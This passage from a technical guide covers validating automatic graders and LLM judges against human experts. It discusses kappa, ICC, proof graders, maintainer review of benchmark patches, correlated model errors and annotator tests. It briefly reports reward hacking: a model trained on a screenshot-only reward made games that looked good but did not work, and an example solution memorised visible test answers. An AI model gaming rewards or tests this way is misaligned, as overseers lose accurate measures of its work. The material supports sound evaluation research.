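When the expert and the grader only pass or fail the work, the obvious statistic is the share of verdicts that match. It can be high by accident if nearly everything passes. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

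$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement to expect if the two gave their verdicts independently, each with their own pass rate. Suppose both pass 90% of the work and they agree on 90% of it. By chance they would both pass a solution 81% of the time and both fail it 1% of the time, so

$$\kappa = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} = 0.44$$

A kappa of 0.44 is a fair description because the grader catches only five of the ten solutions that the expert fails. Out of 100 solutions, the expert and the grader both pass 85, both fail 5, and disagree on the other 10. If each passed half the solutions instead, 90% agreement would mean that the grader catches 45 of the 50 that the expert fails, and kappa would be 0.80.

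Kappa also has a weakness, because it depends on the proportion of good and bad work in the set. Suppose a grader gives the right verdict on 90% of good solutions and 90% of bad ones. Its kappa is 0.80 if half the solutions are good, but 0.59 if 90% are good. Developers who want to compare graders across different sets should therefore also report the error rates on good work and on bad work separately. For grades with several levels, a weighted version of kappa counts near misses as partial agreement.

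### Interchangeable raters

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the pieces of work. Let $\sigma_w^2$ be the variance between pieces of work, $\sigma_r^2$ the variance in how generous the raters are, and $\sigma_e^2$ the variance of the remaining disagreement. For a single rater,

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_w^2 + \sigma_r^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

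If the work varies with a standard deviation of 2 grades, and the raters' generosity and the remaining disagreement each have a standard deviation of 1, the ICC is 4/6, or 0.67. Averaging three raters raises it to 0.86. Some papers use a version that leaves out the variance in generosity, $\sigma_r^2$, which here gives 0.80. That version suits a study in which the same raters grade everything, because their generosity then affects all the work equally, but not a test of whether one rater can replace another.

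To test whether a grader could replace an expert, a developer can calculate the ICC for a panel of experts, swap one of them for the grader, and calculate it again. Both calculations have to use the same work, because the ICC depends on how much the work varies in quality. The same human raters would have an ICC of 0.33 on a set where quality has a standard deviation of only 1 grade.

### A judge that is twice as generous as people

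*CogEvol* (2026) describes models that turn a course outline into slides or interactive web pages for teaching. The reward for a web page combines judgements of screenshots by vision-language models with measurements from a program that operates the page's controls. The developers compared this reward with ratings of 128 pages by people who could not see the rewards. On a common scale from 0 to 1, the reward averaged 0.54 and the human ratings 0.25. However, the two rankings of the pages were fairly close, with a Spearman's $\rho$ of 0.749.

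The difference in level may not harm training, because GRPO subtracts the average score of each group of outputs, which cancels any constant excess in the scores. But the difference would mislead anyone who took 0.54 as a measure of how good the pages were, or who set a pass mark on the reward's scale and expected people to agree with it.

In the same project, changing the judge's instructions affected the level of its scores far more than the order of the pages. With an early set of instructions, the judge gave one model's 500 pages an average of 4.88 out of 5 for scientific correctness, and 91% of the pages got full marks. After the developers added a description of each grade, the average fell to 3.54 and the share with full marks to 3%. The rank correlation between the whole reward and the human ratings rose only from 0.711 to 0.749. The standard error of such a coefficient is about 0.04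 for 128 independent pages, and it is probably larger here because the 128 pages came from only eight prompts. The developers had also used this agreement to choose among candidate instructions, so the final figure is probably somewhat too high.

Some of the disagreement is deliberate. The reward is zero if a page's controls don't respond, however good the page looks. An earlier version of the reward used only screenshots, and a model trained on it learned to make games that looked good but didn't work. Of the 128 pages, 18 got a zero for unresponsive controls, and human raters gave 13 of those some credit. The figures in *CogEvol* don't support its claim that the disagreement is larger for these 18 pages than overall. Their human ratings averaged 0.32 out of 5, or 0.06 on the common scale, compared with an overall gap of 0.29.

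### ProofGrader

ProofGrader, which Ma and colleagues tuned on ProofBench, runs OpenAI's o3 five times with the reference solutions and the marking scheme, and takes the median grade. Its mean absolute error against the expert grades is 0.926 on a 0–7 scale, and its bias is close to zero. It is within one point of the expert grade on 77.7% of proofs, while two experts are within one point of each other on 87.5%, so it is close to but not yet interchangeable with an expert.

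The single-run graders from the same study show that the best grader for order need not be the best for level:

| Model | Background material | MAE | Bias | Kendall's $\tau_b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Solutions and scheme | 0.96 | −0.01 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Solutions and scheme | 1.34 | +0.63 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o | Scheme only | 1.83 | +1.00 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o | Solutions and scheme | 2.20 | +1.82 | 0.48 |

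Gemini orders the proofs of a problem at least as well as o3 but grades more generously. When GPT-4o gets the reference solutions in addition to the grading scheme, it orders the proofs better, but its scores are further from the experts' on average. A developer who looked only at the MAE would leave the solutions out, which would be the wrong decision for picking the best proof. The rank correlations are rough, though, because each problem has only three proofs and so only three pairs to compare.

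Whether the mean or the median is the better way to combine grades from five runs depends on how agreement is measured. The mean has the higher rank correlation with the expert's grades (0.578, compared with 0.540 for the median), but it comes within one point of them only 69.7% of the time. When the grades are whole numbers, the mean can be 1.2 points off in a case where the median is exactly 1 point off and so counts as close.

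Subtracting a constant corrects a grader's bias only if the bias is the same for all work, so it can't correct a grader whose scores span too narrow a range. Without solutions or a marking scheme, o3 scored weak proofs (0 to 2 points) 1.7 points too high on average, and scored strong proofs (5 to 7 points) 0.8 points lower than when it had both.

Ma and colleagues then tested ProofGrader on its intended use, choosing the best of several proofs. They had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems from 2025, and experts graded all 464. The experts gave the proofs that ProofGrader scored highest an average of 4.14 points. Always choosing the best of the 16 would have averaged 4.62, about half a point more per problem. A version of o3 that only marked proofs as correct or incorrect chose proofs that averaged 2.48 points. It gave many proofs the same verdict, so its verdicts couldn't separate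 adequate proofs from excellent ones.

The paper says this result closes 78% of the gap between the pass/fail grader and perfect selection. That percentage depends on choosing a weak starting point, so the half point is the more useful figure. The half point is an average over 29 problems, and all the proofs came from one model, which the grader also uses.

A selection test of this kind is often better evidence than any coefficient, because mistakes among proofs that would never be selected don't affect the result, and other mistakes affect it in proportion to how much worse they make the selected proofs.

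### Grades or comparisons

Experts and graders can also compare two pieces of work instead of grading each one. In the selection test, ProofGrader did better than two methods in which o3 compared proofs. Ma and colleagues say that comparison takes more computation. This is true when every proof is compared with every other, since 16 proofs need 120 comparisons, while ProofGrader grades each proof five times, for a total of 80 gradings. A knockout tournament, however, needs only 15 comparisons.

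*TrustRoboReward* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) asked four vision-language models to judge from videos how well robots had done their tasks. The models' direct comparisons matched human rankings better than their grades from 1 to 5 did. In the paper's training data, about 20% of the pairs had grades that contradicted the result of the direct comparison. A developer who validates a model's comparisons therefore can't assume that its grades are equally good.

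Wang and colleagues make the smallest changes to the grades that remove every contradiction with the comparisons. In their example, four videos have grades of 2, 1, 5 and 3, and the comparisons rank them, from worst to best, as the second, fourth, first and third. In that order the grades are 1, 3, 2 and 5. The method averages the out-of-order 3 and 2 to get 2.5 and rounds up, which gives 1, 3, 3 and 5.

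Contradictions fall from 20% to zero because the method is designed to remove them, however accurate the comparisons are. It counts only reversals as contradictions, so the first and fourth videos now have the same grade even though the comparison found one better. Whether the new grades are closer to human judgement depends on whether the comparisons were right.

### Single items and whole systems

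Half of the 128 pages in the *CogEvol* test came from a small model with weak output, and half from a large model with strong output. If people preferred every page from the large model to every page from the small one, a judge that recognised which model had made each page, and otherwise ranked the pages at random, would get a Spearman correlation of 0.75, the same as the real judge. People's rankings of the two models' pages surely overlapped, and the real judge may well rank pages from a single model correctly, but a coefficient that pools both models' output can't show whether it does. In training, the reward has to rank pages that one model made from one prompt.

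A grader can agree well with experts on single items but poorly on the ranking of systems, or the reverse. Suppose a grader picks the better system's answer on only 55% of tasks. That is poor agreement on single items, but if the grader's errors are independent, the better system will win a majority of 1,000 tasks more than 99% of the time.

A grader can agree closely with true quality on individual answers and still rank two systems in the wrong order. Suppose answers vary in quality with a standard deviation of 20 points, and a grader reproduces each answer's quality exactly, except that it adds 5 points to every answer from system B because of B's style. Its scores correlate with true quality at 0.99 over all the answers, but if system A's true quality is 3 points higher on average, the grader puts B ahead by 2.

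Machine translation has the longest experience with this distinction, because researchers in that field have tested automatic metrics against human ratings for years, notably at the annual WMT conference. One trap is a system that is much worse than the rest. In this invented example, a metric scores five translation systems that people have also rated:

| System | Human rating | Metric |
|---|---|---|
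| A | 83 | 41 |
| B | 82 | 43 |
| C | 81 | 40 |
| D | 80 | 42 |
| E | 40 | 20 |

Across all five systems, the Pearson correlation is 0.99. Without E, it is exactly 0. The metric can tell a terrible system from a decent one, but developers don't need a metric for that, and it is useless for choosing among the four systems they would consider.

Spearman's $\rho$ is less sensitive to the outlier and rises only from 0 to 0.5 when E is added. Pairwise accuracy, the share of system pairs that the metric orders correctly, rises from 50% to 70%. It is also easy to interpret, because it is what a developer choosing between two systems wants to know. The developer should still calculate it separately for systems of similar quality.

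Human averages contain noise too, so we may not know the correct order of close systems such as A and B. Counting only pairs whose human scores differ significantly avoids this problem but leaves fewer pairs. Five systems give at most ten pairs, so a system-level result can be very uncertain even with thousands of rated sentences.

Ties make agreement harder to measure for single translations, because two translations of a short sentence may both be free of errors. Suppose people rate 40% of pairs as equal, and a metric that never ties orders 75% of the other pairs correctly. Its accuracy is 75% if ties are left out, but 45% if they count as failures. A metric that gives every translation the same score would get 40%, which is almost as high. Treating scores within a margin of each other as ties, as described for reference sets, makes the comparison fairer.

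### Would the maintainers accept the code?

SWE-bench Verified scores a patch (a proposed code change) by running tests, some of which are faulty. Maintainers of open-source projects apply a different standard when they decide whether to merge a patch into the project. METR measured how far the two standards differ.

METR recruited four active maintainers of three projects in the benchmark: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. The projects account for 95 of the 500 tasks. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 265 of the patches had passed the tests. The maintainers accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave their reasons, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

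METR also included 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. The maintainers also estimated how close each patch was to being mergeable, and the human patches averaged about 90%. Many of the rejections were therefore over finishing touches, on which maintainers can reasonably differ.

To allow for this, METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%. After the adjustment, acceptance rates were 24.2 percentage points below test pass rates, with a standard error of 2.7. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points.

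The two gaps together imply that the tests passed about 58% of the models' attempts and that maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. Maintainers therefore rejected about 60% of the patches that passed, or about 40% after the adjustment, which METR summarises as roughly half. If maintainers would also reject every patch that failed the tests, the tests and the maintainers agree on 65% of the attempts before the adjustment, and kappa is about 0.36.

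Dividing by 0.68 assumes that every rejection of a human patch was a mistake, and that the maintainers would make the same mistake with 32% of acceptable AI patches and never accept an unacceptable one. If they accepted 10% of unacceptable patches by oversight, about 51% of the patches that passed the tests would be acceptable, instead of 58%, and the true gap would be larger than the adjusted one.

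There could also be errors in the opposite direction. The maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches, which would make the 68% baseline too high and the adjusted gap too large. The baseline is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. Its 95% interval runs from about 55% to 81%, which corresponds to an adjusted gap of 16 to 30 points. METR's standard error does not include this uncertainty. Any baseline below 100% makes the adjusted gap smaller than the raw 34.9 points, but even a baseline of 55% leaves a substantial gap.

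METR also assumes that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. It checked this on 31 such patches for 27 tasks and found one task where valid work had failed the tests. That is 4% of the tasks, though with so few tasks the true rate could be as high as 19%. Correcting for the 4% hardly changed the results.

What the gap means depends on why the patches were rejected. Some didn't fix the reported problem or broke other code, so the tests had missed a functional error. Others worked but were badly written or didn't follow the project's conventions, which the tests were not meant to measure. METR found GPT-5 considerably weaker in code quality than the Anthropic models. Tests that don't measure an attribute on which models differ can also rank the models wrongly, even if the scores are correct for what they cover.

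The maintainers' acceptance rate also rose more slowly than the pass rate, by 9.6 points a year. METR considers this weak evidence, since the standard error is 5.5 points. When the analysis includes only models that led the benchmark at release, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn alone, the acceptance rate rose faster than the pass rate.

The study doesn't show that the models couldn't write mergeable code, because they had only one attempt, whereas a person can revise a patch after reviewers comment on it. METR thinks better instructions might remove many of the faults. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so the gap may be a different size for current systems. The reviews were also artificial, because the maintainers couldn't run a project's usual automatic checks on old versions of its code, and METR asked them to overlook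 missing tests.

### Simple and elaborate rubric graders

Code has tests that a developer can compare with experts, but essays and laboratory plans usually need a rubric and a model to apply it. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, compared five ways of building such a grader on four sets of expert-graded work. The simplest puts the whole rubric and the answer into a single request. The other methods are more elaborate:

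- A language model rewrites the rubric before the grader uses it.
- The grader checks each item on a list separately and adds up the results.
- A language model splits the rubric into smaller criteria, and an algorithm then sets their weights.
- A program called DSPy adjusts the instructions automatically to reduce errors on artificial examples.

The single request usually had the lowest error or came close to it. Error here is the MAE divided by the length of the scale, which makes results on different scales comparable. On HarmBench, a set of answers to harmful requests, GPT-4.1 had an error of 9.8% with a single request and 23.5% with the smaller criteria. Checking items separately sometimes helped weaker models. On a set of biology questions, it cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 26.3% to 15.5%, but GPT-4.1 did slightly better without it.

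Two of the poor results look more like breakdowns than ordinary inaccuracy. On TwistDNA, where agents try to order DNA through a supplier's software, four of the five models had the same error, 18.8%, with the instructions from DSPy. On HarmBench, four of the five had an error of 43.6% or 43.7% with the rewritten rubric. Different models rarely have such similar errors, so these models most likely gave nearly every answer the same score.

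In that case, 18.8% is the error of a grader that ignores what the agent did. GPT-4.1 nano, the smaller model used as the baseline on TwistDNA, had an error of 12.9%, which looks good on its own but much less so next to 18.8%. Dev and colleagues suggest that DSPy fitted the instructions too closely to its artificial examples. Listing how often the grader used each score would have shown whether they are right.

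Dev and colleagues also recruited non-experts to grade two of the sets. Three administrative assistants graded 47 of the essays after some training, and three research assistants graded all 48 biology answers. On the essays, GPT-4.1's error was significantly lower than the non-experts', by 3 points. On the biology answers, it was 5.3 points lower in a plain comparison, but only 1.5 points lower, and no longer significantly so, once the analysis allowed for differences between individual graders. With three people per set, one careless grader can account for much of the difference. Dev and colleagues estimate that the automatic grader was over a thousand times cheaper.

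The table lists these results with the others in this section. For RAND's four sets, it gives GPT-4.1's error with a single request.

| Work graded | Sample | Agreement with experts or other people | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths proofs, 2025 (Ma and colleagues) | 435 proofs | MAE 13% of the scale; 77.7% within one point | Experts within one point of each other: 87.5% |
| Teaching pages, 2026 (*CogEvol*) | 128 pages | Spearman's $\rho$ 0.749 | None |
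| Code that passed tests, 2026 (METR) | 265 patches | About 40% accepted, before adjustment | Merged human patches accepted: 68% |
| School essays, 2026 (Dev and colleagues) | 235 essays | MAE 13.4% of the scale | Non-experts: 15.9% |
| Biology answers, 2026 (same) | 48 answers | MAE 12.0% | Non-experts: 18.7% |
| Answers to harmful requests, 2026 (same) | 596 answers | MAE 9.8% | None |
| DNA-ordering agents, 2026 (same) | 70 runs | MAE 3.8% | None |

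The rows can't be used to rank graders, because MAE depends on how widely the true grades are spread. This makes the 13% on proofs and the 13.4% on essays hard to compare. If nearly all the essays deserved a 3 or a 4 out of 6, a grader could reach a similar figure by guessing. The models in RAND's comparison were also older ones that don't reason at length before answering, so their exact errors are little evidence of how current graders perform, and the advantage of the simple method may not carry over either.

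Beating an untrained assistant shows only that a grader could replace the assistant. To show that it could replace an expert, a developer has to measure each expert's error against the average of the other experts, and the grader's error against that same average. Of the human baselines, ProofBench's 87.5% comes closest to this test, because it compares experts with each other on the grader's scale.

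## When the judges disagree or share the grader's errors

An expert's agreement with a grader is good evidence that the grader is accurate only if the two are independent, meaning that their errors don't come from a common source.

Suppose two judges each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right on 64% of the questions and both wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%. When they agree, they are right 94% of the time (64 out of 68). If they instead always err on the same questions, they agree on 100%, but their agreement is weaker evidence because they are right only 80% of the time, the same as either judge alone.

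An agreement rate doesn't show how accurate the judges are. Two independent judges who are each right 89% of the time agree on 80% of questions, and so do two judges who are each right only 60% of the time but share three-quarters of their errors.

Blind judges aren't necessarily independent. Two copies of a language model may make nearly the same mistakes without seeing each other's verdicts, and a human judge may share an automatic grader's errors. In the running example, a programmer who looked only at the visible tests would rate S7 highly without knowing its score, because S7 contains memorised answers to those tests. An automatic check on hidden inputs would fail S7.

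### How judges come to share errors

Shared errors can enter a validation study in several ways:

- The expert and the grader use the same rubric, as they can with ProofBench's marking schemes.
- The grader belongs to the same model family as the model that wrote the solutions, and overlooks mistakes that it would make itself.
- The expert sees the score before judging. Someone who knows that S7 scored 90 may look for reasons to agree.
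- The developer chooses the grader's instructions on the same data that later serve to report its agreement.

Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) tested in *AltRA-Test* whether language models could stand in for people who label examples, and their results show how much the choice of prompt can matter. With one fixed style of prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. When the best of up to five styles counted for each combination, they passed in 95. Some of the increase is probably real, because different prompts suit different tasks, and some is luck. Separating the two requires testing the chosen prompts on labels that weren't used to choose them.

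### Language models often give the same wrong answer

A developer might ask a model from another company in the hope of an independent judgement. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how different such models are. They used published answers to multiple-choice questions from two leaderboards, Stanford's Helm, with 71 models, and one run by the AI model host Hugging Face, with 349. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

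On Helm, where each question has three wrong options, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, which has more options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared company raised the rate by 6.6 percentage points and a shared base architecture by 7.6. But more accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The regression for Helm predicts that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would give the same wrong answer about 74% of the time. A different company name also doesn't guarantee that two models are independent. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87%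 of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues found no public statement that the models were related.

Random guessing is a weak baseline, since some wrong options are more tempting than others and would attract independent judges too. Mistakes in the answer key also inflate the figures, because two models that both answer correctly are then counted as making the same error. This would affect the most accurate models most.

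The same problem is worse in a third test, where 20 models rated how well CVs matched job descriptions. The models' deviations from the human ratings correlated at about 0.65. But a mistaken human rating makes every model appear wrong in the same direction, so the deviations would correlate at 0.5 even if the human and the models all made independent errors of the same size.

Shared errors also distort scores when one model marks another's answers by comparing them with its own. Suppose the judge answers 80% of the questions correctly and a weaker model answers 60% correctly, failing every question that the judge fails. If the two give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both fail, the judge will mark 60% + 0.6 × 20% = 72% of the weaker model's answers as correct. A stronger model that answers 90% correctly, and fails only questions that the judge also fails, will get 80% +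 0.6 × 10% = 86% at the same rate. The gap between the weaker and stronger models shrinks from 30 points to 14. Kim and colleagues found this pattern on Helm, where judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially ones from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

### Judges that favour similar models

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, examined judges that decide for themselves whether a written answer is right. They put 8,707 questions to 39 models, once with answer options and once without. Nine language models then judged the written answers without access to the correct ones. The multiple-choice answers provided a measure of each model's accuracy and of its similarity to each judge:

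$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the two models agree, calculated from the probabilities they assign to the options, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often two independent models with the same accuracies as these would agree. For two judges that are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the 68% calculated above. The formula has the same form as Cohen's kappa, but its baseline depends on the judges' accuracy instead of how often each judge gives each verdict.

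The judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this is legitimate, because accurate models resemble accurate judges and deserve higher scores. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. In one case the bias appears to have reversed a ranking. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, to be correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama's multiple-choice accuracy was higher (51%, compared with 41% for Qwen2.5-7B).

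These correlations don't show how many points a model gains from being similar to its judge. The control is also imperfect, since a model's accuracy with answer options can differ from its accuracy without them. Still, the result held for all nine judges, so excluding models from the judge's own company isn't enough to remove the bias. Developers should check a sample of each model's answers against known correct ones, because the judge's error may differ from model to model.

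A check that works differently from the grader is often better than a second model. In *CogEvol*, judges that looked only at screenshots rewarded games that didn't work, and another vision-language model might have done the same. A program that operated the controls gave games from the version trained with those judges 18.8 out of 100, compared with 57.6 for the released model. The released model's score is weaker evidence, because its training reward included this kind of check. Human testers, who provide a more independent comparison, found 25% of pages unusable before the fix and 10% after it, though they appear to have tested only 24 and 30 pages.

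### How far noisy ratings limit agreement

Even when errors are independent, noise in the experts' ratings lowers their agreement with the grader. Let $R$ be the reliability of the ratings, the share of their variance that comes from true quality. If the rest is random error unrelated to the grader, then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R}$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the grader's correlation with true quality. If the reliability is 0.64, even a perfect grader correlates at only 0.8 with the ratings. A grader with an observed correlation of 0.6 has an estimated correlation of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 with true quality. Dividing by $\sqrt{R}$ in this way is called the correction for attenuation.

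The correlation between two equally reliable experts who rate the same work separately estimates $R$. Here that correlation would be 0.64, but a perfect grader would correlate at 0.8 with either expert, so a grader can agree with an expert more closely than the experts agree with each other. A grader that correlates at 0.64 with an expert measures true quality about as well as one expert does. Averaging three experts' ratings raises the reliability to 0.84 and the highest possible correlation to 0.92.

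The full formula also divides by the square root of the grader's own reliability. This extra division estimates how well the grader would do if its score were averaged over many gradings, so a developer who will use single scores should leave it out.

The corrected correlation can exceed 1, which is impossible for a true correlation. An observed correlation of 0.85, for example, would become 1.06. This can happen by chance, because the reliability was poorly estimated, or because the grader and the expert share errors. Shared errors raise the observed correlation as if they were agreement about quality, and the correction then enlarges their effect.

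### Careless ratings and several defensible answers

Annotators may disagree because one of them was careless or because the question has more than one defensible answer. Adding annotators helps with carelessness. If each is independently right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the majority of three is right about 90% of the time. But if people can reasonably disagree about whether a joke is offensive, adding annotators only gives a more precise measure of how opinion is divided. Asking the same people again later can help distinguish the two cases, because careless answers often change and considered ones usually don't.

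Another source of variation is how people choose when they consider two answers reasonable but may give only one (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*). In an invented example, 70 of 100 comments are clearly acceptable or clearly unacceptable, and either label is defensible for the other 30. Annotators who have to pick one label call all 30 acceptable. Grader A labels 65 of the clear comments correctly and calls the other 30 acceptable. Grader B labels 69 of the clear comments correctly but calls the other 30 unacceptable. With one label per comment, A matches the annotators on 95 comments and B on only 69. If annotators could mark every defensible label, A would still match them on 95 comments, but B would match them on 99.

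Guerdan and colleagues prove that you can't recover every answer a person considers reasonable from single choices, even if nobody makes mistakes, unless the options already cover every combination. For yes-or-no questions, adding a "maybe" option for cases where both answers are reasonable solves this. In their simulations, one rating per item with complete options was as useful for choosing a grader as three ratings without them. Random annotator mistakes usually did less harm to the choice of grader, because they lower every grader's measured agreement.

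They also compared five language models as judges of toxic online comments. The dataset records only one choice per person, so they had to assume how many people who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". A comment then counted as toxic if at least half of the annotators would accept that label. The table shows how often two of the models made the same decision:

| Assumed share who would also accept "toxic" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Mistral Small |
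|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61% | 6% |
| 10% | 66% | 26% |
| 20% | 68% | 52% |
| 30% | 55% | 84% |
| 40% | 42% | 100% |

The usual measure, agreement with the most common label, selects Claude 3.5 Sonnet in every row. If the true share is 30%, that choice loses 29 percentage points, which is where the paper gets its headline figure of 34% worse performance. But nobody measured the true share, so the experiment can't show which model is the better judge. The jump from 6% to 100% also suggests that Mistral Small labels nearly every comment toxic and that, under the last assumption, nearly every comment counts as toxic. Researchers should ask annotators which answers they would accept before using their labels to choose a grader.

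### The alternative annotator test

When experts disagree, a developer can ask whether the grader represents the group as well as one of its members does. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this question into a statistical test. It needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items:

1. Set one annotator aside. For each item, measure how closely that person's label matches the labels of the others, and how closely the grader's label does.
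2. Calculate the share of items on which the grader does at least as well as the person, $\rho_f$, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the grader, $\rho_h$. Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether $\rho_f > \rho_h - \varepsilon$. The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects the grader's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for untrained ones.
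4. Repeat this for every annotator, and correct for the number of tests. The grader passes if it wins against at least half of them.

The allowance can decide the result. Suppose that in 100 items the grader is closer to the other experts on 25, the expert it is compared with is closer on 30, and they tie on 45. Then $\rho_f$ is 0.70 and $\rho_h$ is 0.75. With an allowance of 0.2, this counts as a win for the grader ($p$ is about 0.02), although the expert was closer more often. If the same happens with two other experts, the grader passes even after the correction. A pass can therefore mean only that the grader isn't much worse than an annotator, although Calderon and colleagues describe a grader that passes as holding an advantage.

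Six language models were tested on ten datasets, and on nine of them at least one model passed with at least one kind of prompt. Within the dataset of skin lesion images, every model tested passed on questions about colour but struggled with questions about shape. A pass supports using the grader in place of another annotator from the same group, for the same question and similar items, but it doesn't show that the group's judgements are correct.

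Unbalanced labels can also produce a misleading pass. Annotators gave summaries the top grade for consistency with their source 89% of the time. A small Mistral model that also gave mostly top grades passed on this question, although its ratings across the whole dataset had a correlation of only 0.12 with the annotators'. Calderon and colleagues propose giving rare labels more weight.

The original test requires the same people to label many of the items. Omar and colleagues' newer version drops this condition. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the grader's, and checks whether disagreement within the panel rises by more than 10%. The 18 models, several of them from 2026, passed only 71 of 201 tests, which suggests that we still can't assume a model can replace a human labeller. Every model tested passed on restaurant reviews, but none passed on persuasion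 or loneliness.

Omar and colleagues checked the test itself on a set of small photographs with known correct labels. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence for the test when people are right 94% of the time, as they were here, but weaker evidence for tasks on which most people make the same mistake.

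### A bias that every annotator shares

A grader can match a typical annotator and still share a bias that all the annotators have. Calderon and colleagues' theorem shows why their test can't detect this. For tasks with categories, the grader with the best possible result always predicts the majority's label, even when the majority is wrong.

Such a bias can make a worse grader look better. Suppose 48% of the variance in expert ratings comes from true quality, 16% from a liking for confident prose that all the experts share, and 36% from individual errors. If these three sources are unrelated, two experts correlate at 0.64, as in the earlier example, and the usual correction treats all of the shared variance as reliable. A grader that measures true quality perfectly correlates at only 0.69 with an expert, while one that measures quality plus the liking for confident prose correlates at 0.80.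 The developer would choose the second grader, and recruiting more experts who share the bias would make its lead more certain.

Omar and colleagues accept that shared bias limits every test that relies on human labels. When they simulated a bias common to the people and the model, their test still passed worse models less than 5% of the time. That result is reassuring only for biases like the simulated one. Finding a shared bias in practice requires evidence that doesn't depend on the annotators' impressions, such as hidden tests, planted errors or the later results of the work. Where no such evidence exists, a second group of annotators with different training or more time can reveal some of the first group's biases.

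### Public votes as a reference

Public votes appear to offer independent judgement on a large scale. On Chatbot Arena, a user writes a prompt, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one (*Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, 2025). The site turns these votes into ratings. On the usual scale for such ratings, a model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of their contests.

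The voters don't know which models they are comparing and haven't seen any benchmark scores. But nobody checks whether they can recognise a correct answer, and they may all prefer particular formats. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* warns that models can overfit to the formats and subjects popular on the site. Individual preferences also vary widely. In most of Omar and colleagues' datasets of preferences between generated outputs, human agreement was below 0.2 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Thousands of votes can still measure the average preference precisely, but that average doesn't measure correctness.

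*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) identified a different problem, the selective publication of scores. Chatbot Arena let a few companies, mainly Meta, Google and Amazon during the period studied, test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. This selection violates the rating method's assumption of unbiased sampling. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. Private submissions to the real site showed that a developer can gain an advantage even when the versions are identical.

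Luck alone is unlikely to explain a gain of 100 points. The highest rating among ten equally good versions exceeds their average by about 1.5 times the random error in one rating. Against opponents of equal and known strength, luck would add 100 points only if each version had about 30 votes. With 3,000 votes each, it would add about 10, so most of a 100-point gain must come from real differences in how much voters like each version.

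This distinction matters for one possible defence of private testing, that every developer tries several versions and releases the best. Collecting new votes after the release would remove the part of the gain due to luck, but not the advantage of companies that can try more versions on the voters than their competitors. It also would not show whether the chosen version gives better answers or only more appealing ones.

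The votes are a more useful reference for some graders than for others. A test suite's errors have little in common with voters' tastes, so the votes can reveal work that passes the tests but that people dislike. A reward model trained on similar preferences may share the voters' errors, so its agreement with the votes is much weaker evidence that it follows true quality.

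## Whether checks made before training predict its results

Testing several graders on a reference set predicts well which one will be best at picking the best of several finished answers. It predicts less well which one will give the best training results, because training changes the outputs that the grader has to score.

### Selection: RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which are previously unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots. A typical item has one right answer and three wrong ones, and the reward model gets credit only if it scores the right answer highest, so guessing gives 25%. A reward model that scores the right answer above any given wrong one 80% of the time would pass 51% of these items if the three comparisons were independent, so scores are lower than on tests that use pairs.

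The method for establishing the right answer differs across the benchmark's six domains. For factual questions, some answers come from models told to insert subtle errors, and two language models must agree on whether an answer is accurate. For precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter u, programs check whether the answer complies. In maths, a majority vote among answers suggests the right one, and a person then checks every item. Safety items are checked with a rubric and by people. In the Focus domain, a language model slightly alters the prompt so that answers to the altered version miss the original question.

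The last domain has questions with several right answers, such as "Name a colour of the rainbow." The reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the right ones. This is the only domain that tests the distances between scores as well as their order.

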